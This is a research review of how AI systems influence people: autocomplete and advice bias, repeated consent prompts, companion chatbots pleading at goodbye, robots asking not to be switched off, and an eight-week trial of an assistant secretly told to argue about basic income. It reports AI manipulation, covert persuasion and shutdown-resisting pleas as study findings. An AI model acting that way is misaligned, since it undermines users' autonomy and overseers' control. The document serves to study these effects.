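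*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested in later experiments whether warnings help in this task. In one experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17% while the AI was on. A replication with 243 people found almost no difference at that stage. The table gives the error rates on the misleading samples from this replication and from the two earlier experiments that had an unaided phase.

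| Experiment | Group | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third | AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 2023, third | Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, third | AI without a warning, then alone | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, third | AI with a warning, then alone | 32% | 15% |
| 2026, third | Alone throughout | 4% | 6% |

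Vicente and Matute conclude from the replication that the warning reduced the errors people carried over once the AI was off. Their reason is that the unwarned group still did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and those two groups did not differ significantly. The gap between them (15% against 24%) suggests the warning may have helped, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

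Warnings have still worked somewhat better here than with autocomplete, probably in part because participants who distrust a recommendation can check it by looking at the cells. Essay writers have nothing comparable to check.

### Bias that grows over a session

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a bias from people to an AI and back to people. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers labeled 65% of new sets "more sad".

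The program amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the faces predict the answers in the training data poorly, a program can improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the program on two other sets of answers, each with a 3% tilt towards "more sad". The program's bias stayed at 3% when the answers were otherwise accurate, but it labelled every set of faces "more sad" when they were otherwise random.

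Fifty new participants then judged 300 sets. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Glickman and Sharot found that participants initially answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the AI, 50.7% in the first of six blocks with it, and 61.4% in the last. Participants gave these initial answers before seeing the AI's answer for that set, so they cannot have been copying it.

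Another group followed the same procedure with answers from other people, who were less biased than the AI, and showed no reliable change. Practice at the task therefore doesn't explain the rise. The share also rose less, to 55.3%, when participants believed that the AI's answers came from a person.

Of the single-session studies here, this one comes closest to measuring a dose-response curve, because it tracks judgement as exposures add up and has a comparison group with equal practice. The results also suggest that the effect has a limit. If people are learning how often the AI answers "more sad", their own share of "more sad" answers should level off near the AI's 65%, and by the last block it was within four percentage points of that.

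Glickman and Sharot found a similar build-up in a task about moving dots. Fifty people worked with a program that overestimated how many dots were moving right, and the bias in their own estimates grew by about one percentage point per block over five blocks. Another 50 worked with an accurate program and became steadily more accurate. In the main version of the experiment, each person used both programs. The accurate one improved people's judgement about as much as the biased one distorted it, but people mistakenly thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

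In another experiment, people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. They picked white men 32% of the time at first, and 38% of the time after briefly seeing pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had depicted financial managers as white men 85% of the time. The choices did not change significantly among people who saw abstract patterns instead. Glickman and Sharot replicated this finding in their own follow-up.

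The experiments tested only one round of the "feedback loop" in the title, from people to AI and back to people. Glickman and Sharot did not train a new AI on the more biased answers, so the snowballing they describe is an extrapolation. They also did not test how long the bias lasts.

### Trust from one recommendation to the next

Clinicians often find out whether an AI was right, but participants in the face experiment never did. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) therefore gave feedback after every decision in their pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. In it, 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 fictional cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. For each case, they accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust on a seven-point scale, and then learned whether the recommendation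 was correct. The researchers had made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong.

Each extra point of trust in one recommendation was associated with 0.27 points more trust in the next. If the link is causal, the effect fades quickly, since a one-point increase would add 0.27 points at the next recommendation, 0.07 at the second and about 0.02 at the third. The link may not be causal, because a passing mood or a habit of giving similar answers on similar screens would also make neighbouring ratings alike. Choudhury and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, describe the result as an association and say that their findings "do not establish real-world clinical effects".

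Trust fell by about half a point over the whole session, and only in one of the two sets of cases, which is a small decline for an AI that was wrong more than half the time. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, although they trusted these less than the correct ones. Many seem to have complied with advice they doubted, with little change in attitude.

### When the user argues back

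Opinions moved much less when people debated a chatbot. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 people and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. Participants stated their view, then either read a fixed statement by an AI, debated a standard chatbot, or debated one that had personal information about them. Their opinions barely shifted, while the chatbots' positions changed more, towards those of the participants. Both sides moved further when the chatbot had personal information, and changes were most likely in exchanges where participants told personal stories.

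The contrast with autocomplete could have several causes. Jiang and colleagues had participants rate and write down their opinions just before the debate, which may have committed them to those views. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had asked weeks earlier. The study by Jiang and colleagues is also fairly small. If its three groups were equal in size, each had about 89 people, and comparing two of them would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or more. Jakesch and colleagues found effects half as large. Comparing people with their own earlier answers is more sensitive, so a large shift is still unlikely.

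The chatbot's shift towards its user's view may matter most, because a chatbot that shifts stops repeating its original view. By the end of the debate, the user may have had little left to resist. Jakesch and colleagues saw the same drift in their writing assistant and used the extra hidden instructions to prevent it. Ordinary chatbots may therefore be less persistent than the assistants in the autocomplete experiments, unless someone designs them to hold a position.

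### Varying the number of suggestions

None of these experiments randomly gave some people few suggestions and others many. In the autocomplete studies, the number depended partly on the writer, because a new suggestion appeared only after a pause. Writers who paused more saw more suggestions, but may also have been less sure what they thought and so easier to influence. So a link between the number of suggestions and the change in opinion would not show that the extra suggestions caused the change.

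Williams-Ceci and colleagues included a fixed list of arguments in their first experiment to test whether information alone could explain the effect. This comparison does not isolate repetition, because people read the list once, before writing, while the suggestions appeared one after another during writing. The assistant's larger effect could come from the number of suggestions, their timing or the experience of writing alongside them.

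Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistant influenced writers' posts about equally from the first sentence to the last. They would have expected a gradual change if its arguments were persuading people. This suggests that each suggestion affected the sentence the writer was working on. Writers' opinions could still have changed gradually, but the survey measured them only once, at the end.

The third experiment by Vicente and Matute came close to separating the effect of a first encounter with the AI from that of a repeated one. People who first met the AI in the second phase made errors on 37% of the misleading samples. Calculating the habituation effect that Wang and Baiocchi define would require comparing that rate with the rate among people who had the AI in both phases, but the experiment had no such group. While the AI was on, errors rose between the first five and the next five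 misleading samples, and they did not rise in the same way among people working alone. This suggests that people came to rely more on the AI, though Vicente and Matute also mention fatigue as a possible cause.

A writing experiment could close much of this gap by randomly varying how often participants see the same argument and showing neutral suggestions the rest of the time, so that everyone is interrupted equally often. Another group could write an essay for the assigned side without suggestions, which would show how much of the change comes from putting the view into words oneself.

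## Asking again after a refusal

Writers in the autocomplete experiments could ignore a suggestion without explicitly rejecting it. A person who taps "Not now" on a prompt has made a decision, and has to make it again when the next prompt appears. A company that keeps asking can get many people to consent without persuading any of them.

If each request has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one yes in ten requests is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, by the formula in the first section. People might accept because they tap in a hurry, misread a button or happen to find the feature useful that day. Requests stop only after a yes, so one mistaken yes is enough to turn the feature on.

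### Telling persuasion from persistence

Real users differ in how willing they are, which changes the pattern. Suppose half of them have a 20% chance of accepting any request and the other half never accept. On the first request, 10% of users accept. By the tenth, most of the willing half have already accepted and are no longer asked, so only about 2.4% of those still being asked accept. After ten requests, about 45% of all users have accepted, although nobody's willingness has changed.

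If the acceptance rate rose with repeated requests, this would suggest that people who had kept refusing had changed, but it wouldn't show whether they had been persuaded or were tired of being asked. To find out, researchers need to know what people think of the action afterwards and whether they later reverse their decision.

| Effect of asking repeatedly | Acceptance rate among people still refusing | Opinion of the action afterwards | Reversals, if reversing is easy |
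|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flat if everyone is alike, otherwise falling | Unchanged | Common |
| People get tired of refusing | Rising | Unchanged | Common |
| People are persuaded | Rising | More favourable | Rare |
| People resist | Falling faster than it would with no effect | Less favourable | Common |

These are tendencies, and several effects can occur at once. The test of reversals also works only if people can easily withdraw the permission, for example when asked directly whether to keep it, because people leave many settings unchanged even when they dislike them.

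### Fatigue

People may also say yes because they are tired of refusing. An AI agent that asks permission for every step could tire its user in the same way. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, tested for this fatigue with cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask whether a website may track its visitors. They recruited Americans to install a browser extension that showed its own banners for a week and carried out people's choices where it could. One group saw a banner at most once every ten minutes, and the other at most once an hour.

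The first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%. Acceptance was 0.9 percentage points higher in the first group, with a standard error of 3.7 points. This is no evidence of an effect, but it doesn't rule out one of several points in either direction. The experiment tested more requests of the same type from different websites, and people may respond differently when one company keeps asking after they refuse.

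People did become more likely to close the banner without choosing, by about two percentage points a day. Farronato and colleagues think this was probably because participants were losing interest in the study. About 52% of participants believed that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. A tired user may therefore share data without having agreed to it.

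### Commitment and concession

Two well-known sales techniques also use a sequence of requests. *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2023) explains the psychology behind both. The foot-in-the-door technique begins with a small request that most people grant. They then see themselves as helpful and accept a larger request to stay consistent with that image. For example, an assistant might ask to look up one friend's number before asking for the whole address book.

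The door-in-the-face technique begins with a request so large that most people refuse it, followed by a smaller one. People tend to see the smaller request as a concession and feel they should make one in return. In the first of Cialdini's classic experiments, 50% of people agreed to a small favour after refusing a large one, compared with 17% of people who heard only the small request. A later replication by Genschow and colleagues found rates of 51% and 25%.

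A phone prompt that repeats the same words every week uses neither technique, because the user hasn't already agreed to something and the company hasn't made a concession. Asking again without a concession may make people less likely to agree. In another of Cialdini's experiments, one person made the large request and a different person made the small one. Only 10.5% agreed to the small request, compared with about 32% of those who heard it alone. Evidence for the door-in-the-face technique therefore doesn't support repeating the same request as a way to get agreement.

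### Reactance

Being asked again can also provoke reactance, which makes people more determined to refuse. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) studied how reactance depends on a chatbot's wording. They asked 158 people to imagine situations in which they intended to ignore good advice, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. A chatbot then told them bluntly what they should do instead, suggested it politely, or voiced disapproval as if by accident.

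On seven-point scales, people rated their anger at 2.45 and the threat to their freedom at 2.75 with the blunt chatbot, compared with 1.73 and 2.00 with the polite one. They also found the polite chatbot more persuasive, at 3.44 against 2.62. The chatbot that hinted at disapproval caused about as much anger as the blunt one. Even the blunt messages caused only mild anger on average, perhaps because people were playing a part and the dinner wasn't real.

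Each person got one piece of advice in each of two situations, so the experiment can't show whether politeness still helps at the sixth request. Some participants found the polite chatbot boring, and a courteous phrase may become irritating when repeated. Cox and colleagues also cite an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which people complied more with a direct request followed by a reminder that they were free to refuse than with a direct request alone or a polite one. That reminder would be hard to believe from a system that had ignored the last five refusals.

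### Interfaces that make people refuse again

A dark pattern is an interface design that confuses or pressures people into a choice. Nagging is the dark pattern of prompting people again after they have declined. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) found nagging on 15% of websites and apps, and on 30% when people were registering or deleting an account. Nagging takes companies little effort. Hung (2021) points out in *Keeping Consumers in the Dark* that companies can send marketing messages automatically, whereas a door-to-door seller has to return in person.

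The best-known experiment on interfaces that make people refuse several times is Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They offered 1,963 people a plan to protect their data and guard against identity theft. Participants believed they would have to pay for it, but the researchers never charged anyone. Deceptive Design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined* describes the screens. In the mild version, people who wanted to refuse had to choose "Other options" and then select a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, which led to another screen. The aggressive version had more screens, with a countdown timer that stopped people from clicking straight through.

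Strahilevitz (2022) reports the results in a presentation to California's privacy regulator. In the control group, 11% of people accepted the plan, compared with 26% in the mild group and 42% in the aggressive group. Counting people who abandoned the experiment as refusals lowers the last figure to 37%, which implies that roughly one in eight people in the aggressive group quit before the end. Quitting is also a way to refuse, and an analysis that includes only people who finish can easily miss it.

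The extra refusals came with loaded wording, hidden options and a timer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Some people also signed up by accident. The closing questions covered people's mood and how free they had felt to refuse. The answers can reveal pressure, but not whether anyone came to think the plan was worth having.

Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues later tested nagging separately from other dark patterns. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes the experiment, in which more than 1,700 people signed up for what looked like a new video-streaming service and made six choices about privacy. Some saw prompts to reconsider privacy-protecting choices they had already made. Others faced preselected options, extra clicks or less visible information. The researchers asked half of the participants to protect their privacy as much as possible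 and the other half to choose as they normally would.

Nagging on its own led more people to give up data, and several of the dark patterns worked even on people whose task was to protect their privacy. *Designed to Deceive*, from the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science, reports that this task gave some protection but many people still gave way. This looks like compliance rather than attitude change, since people who were trying to refuse tracking are unlikely to have decided during a short sign-up that they welcomed it. They more likely agreed out of haste, confusion or a wish to get through the form. All the prompts came within one session, so the experiment can't show what happens when a request returns every week and people have time to think in between.

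### Requests from robots

A robot's request may be harder to refuse than a pop-up's, because people tend to treat robots as social partners. Büttner and colleagues tried the door-in-the-face technique with a humanoid robot in a pedestrian zone in Goslar, Germany. The robot asked 53 passers-by to help international students for two hours a week over the next two years. If they refused, it asked them to help at a single two-hour event instead. Another 49 people heard only the smaller request.

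The technique did not work. Of the people who heard both requests, 41.5% agreed to one of them, compared with 51.0% of those who heard only the small one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Surprisingly, 13 people agreed to the two-year commitment. Of the 40 who refused it, only nine accepted the smaller request. The most willing people had already agreed to the large request and so were not among those 40, which means the low rate doesn't show that the large request put people off. The same selection problem makes acceptance rates fall when a company keeps asking.

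The robot also asked only whether people could imagine helping "in principle". Saying yes committed them to little, which may explain why so many accepted the large request. By contrast, Büttner and colleagues cite a study by Lee and Liang in which the foot-in-the-door technique worked well for a robot. People's wish to be consistent may help a robot more than a feeling that they owe it a concession, but two studies are too few to tell.

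Other experiments have robots ask people not to switch them off. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, told 106 people to turn off a robot at the end of a shared session. The robot then asked them not to, and 33% left it on. People were more likely to leave it on if they had positive attitudes towards robots, or if the request made them tense or uncomfortable. Discomfort can evidently lead people to comply as well as resist, at least when complying means doing nothing.

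Őrsi and colleagues describe two earlier studies with a similar set-up. Horstmann and colleagues let people switch a robot off, and about a third left it on when it objected. In an experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, everyone switched the robot off, but people hesitated almost three times as long if it had behaved intelligently and agreeably. These experiments measured the effect of a single unexpected plea, so they don't show whether a second one would have persuaded more people or made them switch the robot off sooner.

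In 2013, Cormier and colleagues tested something closer to repeated pressure. They had a robot prod people to continue a tedious task each time they tried to stop. Some kept working while objecting, which is still compliance because they did what the robot asked.

### Pressure at goodbye

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, now use similar pleas on a large scale. When a chatbot pleads with a user to stay after a goodbye, it is asking them to reverse their decision to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured how often this happens in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations across six popular apps, each ending with a goodbye.

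In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained emotional manipulation, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none. The most common kind of manipulation suggested that the user was leaving too soon. The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship. They probably affect a smaller share of all conversations, since people don't always say goodbye. In three collections of real chatbot conversations, farewell phrases appeared in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations.

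De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

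| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| The chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| The user hasn't answered its question | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| The user is leaving too early | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| The chatbot exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

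Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one, but the messages counted as engagement were often refusals. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, and in 75.4% of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, and some promised to come back later. Others were annoyed, especially when the chatbot pretended to hold on to them. About a third of the people who replied to that message reacted negatively, and one asked whether it was a threat.

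Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words, but not why they stayed longer. Angry people seem to have written a short protest and left. The chatbot's hint that it had one more thing to say worked mainly by making people curious. It gave them a new reason to stay, so their change of plan doesn't show that a plea had worn them down. Enjoyment did not explain any of the increases. A company that looked only at message counts could not tell whether a rise came from curiosity or anger.

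The hint did not increase people's intention to stop using the app, but the needy and coercive replies increased it sharply. Resistance therefore seems to depend on whether people recognise the pressure, as well as on how much it changes their behaviour. People had only imagined using the app when they gave these ratings, and those who say they intend to quit may not do so.

In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. None of the experiments randomly varied the number of pleas. The chatbot sometimes pleaded again, but only with people who had stayed to talk, so their behaviour can't show the added effect of a second plea.

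### Steering that people do not notice

Repeated requests are easy to notice, but other kinds of pressure are less obvious. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand or slipped in something they had not asked for. They could flag any reply that seemed manipulative, but 80% of them never flagged a manipulative one.

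Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. Warnings shown at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%, but people who saw them did not flag significantly more replies or report greater awareness afterwards. When the warning also required a written response, people followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either other figure. Timely warnings may work better than the general ones that failed in the autocomplete experiments, though each group here had only about 30 people.

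Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not test repeated requests, but their results suggest a limit to reactance. People can resent pressure only if they feel it, so varied suggestions that lean the same way may cause less anger than asking for the address book every Monday.

### Whether the refused action came to seem acceptable

None of these studies shows that people came to find an action acceptable after first refusing it, and most did not measure this. They recorded whether people signed up, shared data, left a robot running or kept typing, and their questions about feelings were mostly about the pressure. The clearest evidence of what people thought suggests that they complied without agreeing. People who were trying to protect their privacy gave up data anyway, and people who stayed to answer a chatbot often repeated that they were leaving.

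The refused actions, such as buying an unwanted plan or staying ten minutes too long, also mostly affected the participants themselves. In the contacts example from the first section, part of the objection is that friends have not agreed to have their numbers shared. These experiments don't show whether nagging overcomes a person's reluctance to spend their own money more or less easily than a belief that they would be wronging someone else.

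Someone who gives in may still change their view later. They may look back and infer that they can't have minded very much, just as people may infer their opinion from an essay they have just written. Kelman's experiment with schoolchildren suggests that this is less likely under heavy pressure. People can tell themselves that they agreed only to make the prompts stop. If so, the sixth prompt may get a yes without doing much to change what the user thinks of the request.

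## Trials lasting weeks: political views

Researchers who study political persuasion measure opinions directly, unlike most who study repeated requests, and some now follow the same people for weeks. The fullest evidence comes from the eight-week trial described in the first section.

### An assistant with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Like commercial assistants, it offered web search, file uploads and voice conversations. People who already used another AI could import a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks, everyone used an ordinary version and earned money for weekly tasks such as planning a trip, so the persuasion came from an assistant they already knew. Average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point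 scale.

The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income. Another 1,106 kept the unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

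The assistant was instructed to mention basic income in passing when a conversation already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and had to leave the subject alone if nothing led to it naturally. A second AI model checked the results, and the service deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

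Several of these choices should have made persuasion easier. Few Americans have settled views on basic income, politicians in both main parties have backed similar ideas, and many everyday subjects lead to it. But the quiet arguments shifted opinion by only 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a vote. The quiet arguments moved the result by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

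Dropout is unlikely to explain the difference. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, and respondents had similar characteristics across groups.

### How rarely politics comes up

People in the quiet-persuasion group had about 65 conversations each, and the assistant mentioned basic income in only about two of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and economic conversation starters to its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the quiet-persuasion group had encountered the topic, which would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks.

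Other political subjects came up even less often: economic problems in 1.8% of conversations on the service, the war in Iran in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Only about 0.7% concerned the 2026 midterm elections, although the trial ran in the months just before them.

Commercial assistants show a similar pattern. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, for the last week of September 2026. Elections or voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and people asked for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also reports that politics made up about 0.5% of conversations, ranking next to home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by about 20% in states with primaries in May, which would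 raise it from 0.5% to only 0.6%.

If 0.51% of conversations are about elections, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections about once every 20 weeks. Anthropic's broader category, which includes public policy and social issues, makes up 5.75% of conversations, so the same person would have one about every 12 days. Some people talk about politics far more often, but they are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

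Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to discuss a chosen topic. The biased autocomplete experiments also guaranteed it, because everyone had to write about the issue on which the assistant was slanted. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that outside such experiments, getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

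This obstacle applies to arguments that have to fit into a conversation. A pop-up asking for a user's contacts can appear whether or not the user has mentioned friends, so the low exposure in this trial doesn't mean that people rarely see permission requests or offers to buy something.

### The effect on people who heard the argument

The figure of 0.034 SD is an average over everyone who had the modified assistant, including those who never heard it argue about basic income. To estimate the effect on people who did, Velez and colleagues divided the average by the increase in exposure. Among people who answered the final survey, having the modified assistant raised the share who heard it argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% who encountered the topic, partly because some mentions took no clear side. The calculation is roughly:

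effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The estimate is 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136. If about half of the group heard the argument and nobody else changed, the people who heard it moved about twice as far as the group average.

The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction affected opinions only through conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. If mentions that took no side also changed opinions, 0.068 is too high. The calculation also assumes that the instruction didn't make anyone less likely to hear the argument, which seems safe.

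People who heard the quiet argument moved less than a fifth as far as people did after the open conversation, who moved by about 0.36 SD, so the argument's rarity alone doesn't explain the small average. The quiet arguments were also much shorter. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, while people might have heard a quiet argument weeks before the survey. When Velez and colleagues looked at people whose conversations had recently offered an opening to bring up basic income, the estimates were larger.

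| People included | Time of measurement | Effect of having the modified assistant (SD) | Effect on people reached (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | End of eight weeks | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| People with an opening in the last seven days | End of eight weeks | 0.059 | 0.087 |
| People with an opening in the last 24 hours | End of eight weeks | 0.099 | 0.14 |
| People who had the open conversation | Immediately afterwards | Does not apply | 0.36 |

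One would expect this if the effect of a brief mention fades within days. But people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't, and Velez and colleagues warn against reading these subgroup results as causal.

The effects of open conversations also fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at that rate, it would be between 0.13 and 0.15 SD after a month. That is still about twice the estimate for people who heard the quiet arguments, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline comparison.

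### Whether more mentions had more effect

Seven weekly surveys during the trial asked one question about basic income. Differences between the groups ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, none of them statistically significant, and showed no clear growth. However, growth would have been hard to detect. Two-thirds of the group had not encountered the topic by the end of the fifth week, and each weekly estimate had a standard error of 0.017 to 0.020 SD, large enough that a steady rise from zero to 0.034 SD could easily have gone undetected.

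Velez and colleagues also tested whether opinions changed more among people whose conversations gave the assistant more openings to bring up basic income. To predict the number of openings, they replayed each person's conversations from before the trial through an assistant with the hidden instruction and counted how often it brought up basic income. During the trial, the third of people with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The effect on opinion was no larger among people with more predicted openings, changing by −0.003 SD (interval −0.045 to 0.038) for each standard deviation increase.

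The test has little power to distinguish a flat dose-response curve from a gently rising one. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the group average of 0.034 SD, which came from about 1.2 such conversations per person, works out to roughly 0.03 SD each. The top third had about one more conversation than the bottom third, so it should have moved about 0.03 SD further. The top and bottom thirds of a group typically lie about two standard deviations apart, so the interval allows for both a 0.03 SD difference and no difference.

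The researchers also did not randomise how often the assistant raised the topic. Someone who often asks about wages and benefits may already have thought more about basic income, which could hide an effect of extra mentions.

The trial is therefore strong evidence that a few brief mentions over eight weeks do little to change opinion. It involved thousands of people using an assistant for their own purposes, and the confidence interval excludes a large average effect. It is weak evidence about frequent repetition, because most people received hardly any repetition. In Cacioppo and Petty's experiment, agreement with a recorded argument peaked at the third hearing, whereas in this trial the assistant argued its side to the average person about once.

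The trial is also weak evidence about more forceful persuasion. In an earlier pilot on the same service, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. For about half of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of the subtle arguments about basic income. Hidden persuasion can evidently work better when people are already discussing the subject and the assistant can argue at length.

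Velez and colleagues list limitations that suggest effects outside the study could be smaller or larger. They expect even smaller effects on issues where people have firmer views, and they had paid people to use the service and added features that created openings for persuasion. But they deliberately kept the assistant's instruction mild, and a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive or have it draw on biased sources. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks beforehand, and knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. People may also grow more attached to an assistant over time, which could change how they receive its suggestions.

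### What users noticed

Even these restrained arguments affected what people thought of the assistant. People who received them were more likely than those with the unmodified version to say that the assistant seemed biased, by 0.120 SD, and that it was trying to persuade them, by 0.128 SD. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, each by 0.113 SD. All these shifts are under 0.15 of a point on a five-point scale, and they only just reached statistical significance after Velez and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. But they are larger than the shift in opinion on basic income.

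The surveys may have made people more suspicious. Participants answered a question about basic income every week, so they might have been more likely to notice an assistant bringing up the same policy than they would be in ordinary life.

People didn't use the assistant significantly less during the trial, and they trusted it about as much as people in the other groups did. Their continued use is weak evidence that they didn't mind, since they had to hold ten conversations a week to earn the $4. Without payment, some of those who said they were less willing to continue might have left.

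The open conversation was far more conspicuous. People rated it 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them than others rated a neutral chat, and it still changed many more minds. People can therefore be persuaded even when they notice the attempt, though noticing can weaken the effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this in the debate experiment described earlier by telling some people that the chatbot was biased against their side. If users of a quietly slanted assistant decide for themselves that it is biased against their side, later mentions may have less effect than the first.

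A company could have its assistant try to persuade users more openly, but users might like the replies less. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages to which the assistant had replied with a subtle mention of basic income, and generated openly persuasive replies to the same messages. A program trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the subtle reply higher in 67% of the pairs. Among pairs where the openly persuasive reply did argue about basic income, the figure was 80%. These scores are predictions, so they only suggest how real users would react.

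### Four conversations about the same topic

Carrillo and colleagues gave 770 Italians a much larger dose, and the participants' convictions remained largely stable. Each person had four weekly conversations about one topic: climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Each conversation lasted ten exchanges, so everyone received 40 replies on their topic.

After every conversation, people rated from 1 to 100 how strong they found their initial arguments, as a measure of conviction. They also rated how much the conversation had changed their views. Answers to the second question varied more, and people who trusted AI more tended to report more change. Carrillo and colleagues interpret these reports as a sense of having been influenced, which someone might have after learning a lot from a discussion, even if their position stayed the same.

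People rated their conviction only after each conversation, so the first rating already included any effect of the first conversation. If that conversation changed people's views and the next three merely maintained the change, the ratings would look just as stable as if none of the conversations had any effect. The stable ratings suggest that the later conversations added little on average, but they can't show how much the first conversation changed people's views.

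The study also encouraged resistance by offering people ready-made replies, during the first three exchanges, that told the AI it was wrong or asked whether it was sure. Only 814 of the 2,545 people the researchers set out to recruit completed all four conversations, so the results may not apply to people who would find such discussions tedious. *Talk2AI* (2026), a companion paper on the data, criticises most research on AI persuasion for treating attitude change as a single end-point. A rating before the first conversation would have made the study a stronger test of change over time.

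### How long one conversation lasts

Whether repeated suggestions add up depends partly on how much of one suggestion's effect remains when the next arrives. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. People discussed British policy proposals with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Participants rated their agreement with the proposals from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and 2,782 of them rated the proposals again five to ten months later.

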